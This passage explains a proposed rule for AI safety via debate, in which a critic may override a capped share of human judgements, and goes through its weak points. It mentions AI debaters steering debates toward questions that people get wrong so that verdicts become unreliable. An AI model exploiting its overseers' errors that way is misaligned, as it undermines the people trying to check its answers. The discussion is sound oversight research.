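People share weaknesses too. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Even a varied panel of people will therefore make some of the same mistakes.

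In 2025, Irving proposed accepting that people will get some questions wrong and requiring arguments that hold up anyway. This turns the idea of letting debaters block unreliable human judgements into a definite rule:

1. The critic chooses a test that marks the questions on which it distrusts human judgement.
2. The debate proceeds as usual, but whenever it reaches a marked question, the critic may replace the human answer with any answer it likes.
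3. The test may mark no more than a fixed share of all questions, such as 1%.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors in that share of the questions. In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 studies find a drug effective, the critic has to reverse 17 judgements to win, so the proposer wins if the limit is ten. An argument with 100 necessary steps fails if the critic is allowed to reverse even one.

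The full test would be too large to write down, so a saved copy of the critic takes its place, as in cross-examination. The developers also ask the copy about a random sample of questions to make sure it does not object too often.

It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people ordinarily face, debaters could steer nearly every debate to the few that people get wrong. The verdicts would then be unreliable even though the assumption about human error was true. Developers could instead define it as a share of the questions that debates actually produce, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of those.

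A commenter pointed out that the rule might also give the critic too much power. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular bridge is safe. Questions about that bridge are a tiny part of all the questions anyone could ask, so the critic could mark them all and stay well below 1%. No proposer could then show that the bridge is safe, however good its evidence.

Another commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams who have more time. The other was to raise the limit on errors until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. That would find the highest error rate the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate might still be higher.
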